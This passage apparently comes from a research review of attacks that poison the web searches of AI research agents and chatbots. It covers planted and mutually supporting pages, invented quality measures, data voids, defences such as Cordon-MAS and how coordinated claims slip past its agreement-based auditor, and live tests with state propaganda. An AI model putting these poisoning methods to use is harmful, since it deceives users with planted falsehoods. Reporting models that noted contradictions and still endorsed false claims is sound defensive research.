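| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% |

*Share of all runs.*

The paper's abstract states that 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text. In the detailed results, however, this is the share of reports that named the product among runs that retrieved the edited page. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%.

Success depended heavily on the topic. Among runs that retrieved the edited page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the edited page. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

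Zhang and colleagues compared the citations of commercial products but didn't attack the products, because that would have meant putting false text on the live web. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's product. OpenAI's agent may therefore be harder to attack through such pages, although it could read them without citing them.

Blocking user-generated sites stops this attack. The researchers warn that it makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't measure the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible, so it remains unclear how much worse blocking makes the reports.

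### Pages that support one another across searches

Coordinated passages can fill a fixed top-k, as an earlier section described, but to do the same to an agent, an attacker needs pages that appear in several different searches. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, describes two studies of this. In *Breadcrumbing* (2026), agents often searched further and found evidence that outweighed a single planted page, but attacks worked much better when every search returned a planted result and those results fitted together.

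*HAE-GEO* (2026) tested ten agents on a collection of about 72,000 genuine pages and 770 planted ones. The agents were worse at recognising suspicious evidence when planted pages corroborated one another. Searching repeatedly made their final answers more resistant but didn't improve recognition, which suggests the agents were diluting false evidence rather than identifying it.

Luo and colleagues also ran 3,520 simulated research sessions. Agents using Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3 had to recommend one of several invented products, and without an attack they always picked the best one. The attacker could add three pages on three new websites.

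When the false pages claimed that the attacker's product was the best, the agents recommended it in 0% of sessions with 18 genuine pages about that type of product and 6% of sessions with six. When the false pages promoted an invented measure of quality on which the product scored well, the figures rose to 16% and 28%. Genuine reviews contradicted the direct claim, but none mentioned the invented measure, so the attacker had in effect created a small data void inside a well-covered topic.

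A prompt telling the agents to verify claims cut the attack success rate from 20.0% to 8.8% for the Qwen and DeepSeek models, largely because the agents often recommended nothing. This also reduced the share of correct recommendations under attack from 73.1% to 66.2%. Without an attack, the prompt reduced that share from 100% to 86.2%.

The researchers' own defence flags pages that the agent found only by searching for a term from a single website. It cut the attack success rate to 15.0% and did no harm when there was no attack, but it barely helped when a second planted site used the same term.

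### Noticing a contradiction and still using the claim

A model may recognise that evidence is suspicious and still base its answer on it. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) call this the "monitoring-control gap". They told DeepSeek-Chat to look for contradictions among the retrieved passages, ignore suspicious information and answer "I don't know" when in doubt. On two question sets, this reduced the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%. They report that the model endorsed the planted claims even though its written reasoning had identified contradictions.

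The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers also report that the model answered "I don't know" to 82% of the attacked questions. This and the 24% add up to 106%, so either some answers must have counted as both or the figures must come from different runs.

The study by Zhu and colleagues provides clearer evidence. Before the main experiment, five models with web search checked each false document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, which were among the five, then adopted the false conclusions when they ran the research agents. They could identify each document as false when that was their only task but often failed to use this ability while writing a long report.

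Detecting bad pages in a separate step that can remove them may help. Dong and colleagues found that a warning in the agent's prompt did little, but that attack success fell by about half when GPT-4.1-mini screened the search results first. The screening step caught only 44.2% of the bad pages, so missed pages were still a large part of the problem.

### Separating reading, auditing and writing

Cordon-MAS prevents the component that writes the answer from seeing any retrieved text. It has four components, each a language model with limited access:

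1. The Extractor reads the documents and turns them into short claims in a fixed format, each with its source.
2. The Auditor sees the claims but not the documents, and rejects claims that look risky.
3. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims answer the question, conflict or are insufficient.
4. The Synthesizer writes an answer using only the claims that the Gate has approved.

The Auditor gives each claim $c$ a risk score:

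$$R(c) = I(c)\,(1 - S(c))$$

Here $I(c)$ measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and $S(c)$ is the share of other documents' claims about the same thing that agree with it. The Auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65, so it targets those that have a large effect on the answer but little support in other documents.

On 50 questions from each of five question sets, the attack success rate fell from 27.5% with ordinary RAG to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG. The main tests used DeepSeek-Chat, and results were similar with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B. All of these models are old, and the tests used fixed collections rather than live search.

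Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the audit contributes more to the improvement than keeping untrusted text away from the writer, which is the explanation they give. In a separate set of runs, the full system had an average attack success rate of 6%, which rose to 41% without the Auditor. That is higher than the 27.5% for ordinary RAG in the main test, though the runs may not be exactly comparable. The writer still saw no documents when the Auditor was removed, so converting a false page into a list of claims doesn't make the claims safe.

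The audit relies on agreement, so it has the same weakness as a vote. In the five-passage bridge example, three planted passages give 1937. Each agrees with two of the other four, so $S$ is 0.5. If influence can't exceed 1, the risk score is at most 0.5 and the Auditor never rejects that date. The two passages that give 1931, the true date, each agree with only one of the other four, so their scores can reach 0.75 and the Auditor could reject them.

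In the researchers' tests, planted claims that supported one another got past the Auditor 70.3% of the time, and 63.3% got through the whole system. Results also varied between samples of questions, with an attack success rate of 2.0% in one sample from a set of scientific claims and 26.5% in another.

Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions when there was no attack. Its answers were right 78% to 86% of the time, compared with 46% to 67% for ordinary RAG. If unanswered questions count as failures, Cordon-MAS answered about 49% of all questions correctly and ordinary RAG about 53%. The system is a reasonable choice where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

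### Tests on live products

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship he had invented. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. One page was enough because nobody else had written about the subject.

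Chatbots did much better in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. NPR found that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots but still disputed the false stories most of the time.

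The results were worse for topics with little reliable coverage. For Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers wrote questions about claims that appeared on sites aligned with the Russian government but had little or no mainstream coverage. They collected 128 answers about false or contested claims from each of two models:

| Model | Repeated the claim | Presented it as true, among answers that repeated it | Flagged or contradicted it, among answers that repeated it |
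|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 28% | 60% |
| Mistral Large | 71% | 48% | 20% |

Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%. The models repeated the claims at almost the same rate but described them very differently.

The researchers also tested a list of 191 sites for Claude's search tool to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, possibly because sites missing from the list carried the same claims. The sample is too small to rule out a real effect.

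Chatbots don't always exclude officially banned sources. The European Union has blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik since 2022. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned outlets.

### Why the tests give different pictures

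The choice of topic probably explains much of the difference between the NPR and Global Disinformation Index results. Journalists and fact-checkers have often rebutted well-known propaganda, so an agent that searches for it will find the rebuttals. The Index deliberately chose claims that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. A chatbot could therefore do well on the first kind of claim and badly on the second, even if it treats sources with the same care in both cases.

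Tests also differ in what they count as failure. Claude's failure rate in the Index's study is 70% if repeating a claim counts as failure and 20% if only presenting it as true does. A good answer can also mention a claim. In the product tests by Luo and colleagues, every DeepSeek report under that attack mentioned the attacker's invented measure, but only 7.5% ranked the attacker's product in the top two.

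Simulations usually place a false page directly in the search results, whereas on the live web the agent has to find it. In the supplement test by Zhang and colleagues, Co-STORM retrieved the edited text in only 21.5% of runs. It named the invented compound in 46.5% of those runs, or 10% of all runs. The 46.5% rate better reflects how the agent handles false evidence, while the 10% rate is closer to what users would experience.

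A test of a few American products in English would miss problems found in other languages and in other countries' products. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English, though this doesn't show that the models used those pages. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time.

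### When no independent source exists

In a data void, checks that compare sources have nothing to compare. A majority vote returns the only answer available. The count of evidence roots is one, the same as for a true fact that only one person has recorded. Searching again may find more pages, but they will often repeat the first one. An exclusion list can remove the false page without supplying a true one.

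The absence of confirmation can still be informative if independent sources would probably have covered the claim had it been true. If false claims almost never get independent confirmation, the formula for a fact missing from a knowledge graph also applies here, with $c$ now the probability that the system would find such confirmation of a true claim. For a claim that starts with even odds, finding no confirmation lowers the probability that it is true to about 9% if $c$ is 0.9, but only to about 47% if $c$ is 0.1.

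One question in the Index was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Several independent groups track the front line closely, so their silence is strong evidence against the claim. Silence about the opening date of a small bridge is very weak evidence, because few people would have written about it. An operator can estimate $c$ by running the same searches for similar events that are known to have happened.

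### Abstaining, attributing and reporting a failed search

Mistral gave eight different answers to the Volnoye question. Some presented the Russian claim as fact, some attributed it to the Russian defence ministry, and some added a warning. In others, Mistral found no evidence for the claim and didn't repeat it. This inconsistency suggests that an operator shouldn't leave the presentation of single-source claims entirely to the model.

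Abstaining avoids spreading a false claim but also withholds true ones. In NewsGuard's earlier audits, chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Meanwhile, the share of answers that repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that answering more questions and searching the web also made the chatbots more useful for some prompts. A system that always abstains when it finds only one source would be little use for local history or breaking news, and an attacker could stop it from answering on other topics by planting contradictions.

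Attribution gives the reader the claim along with a reason for caution. "The Russian defence ministry says it has captured Volnoye" is true even if Russia hasn't captured the village. But attribution helps only if the reader recognises the source and the wording doesn't present the claim as true. One of Mistral's answers named the ministry as its source but began by stating that Russia had taken the village. A planted page can also falsely attribute its claim to a respected institution, so the system should name the page it read unless it has found the institution's own statement.

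Attribution alone doesn't tell the reader that a search for confirmation found none. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to the Russian ministry, but also said that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media, and named independent monitors it had searched for confirmation without finding any. Even a reader who knows nothing about the ministry or the outlets can see that the claim has only one origin.

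However, a generator can falsely claim that a search found nothing as easily as it can invent a citation. Software should allow such a claim only if the retrieval log shows that the system ran suitable searches. The answer should also name the places searched, because finding nothing after one vague query is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in the archives most likely to hold the fact.

For most questions with a single source, it seems better to name the source and report what the search found than to abstain. Suppose the planted travel guide is the only page that gives an opening date for the Tarn Street Bridge. A good answer would be "One travel guide gives 1937. A search of the council archive and the local newspaper found no opening date." The reader still sees the false year, but can tell how little supports it and where to look next. Abstaining makes more sense when acting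 on a false claim could cause serious harm, as with a medicine dose, because some readers will ignore any warning.
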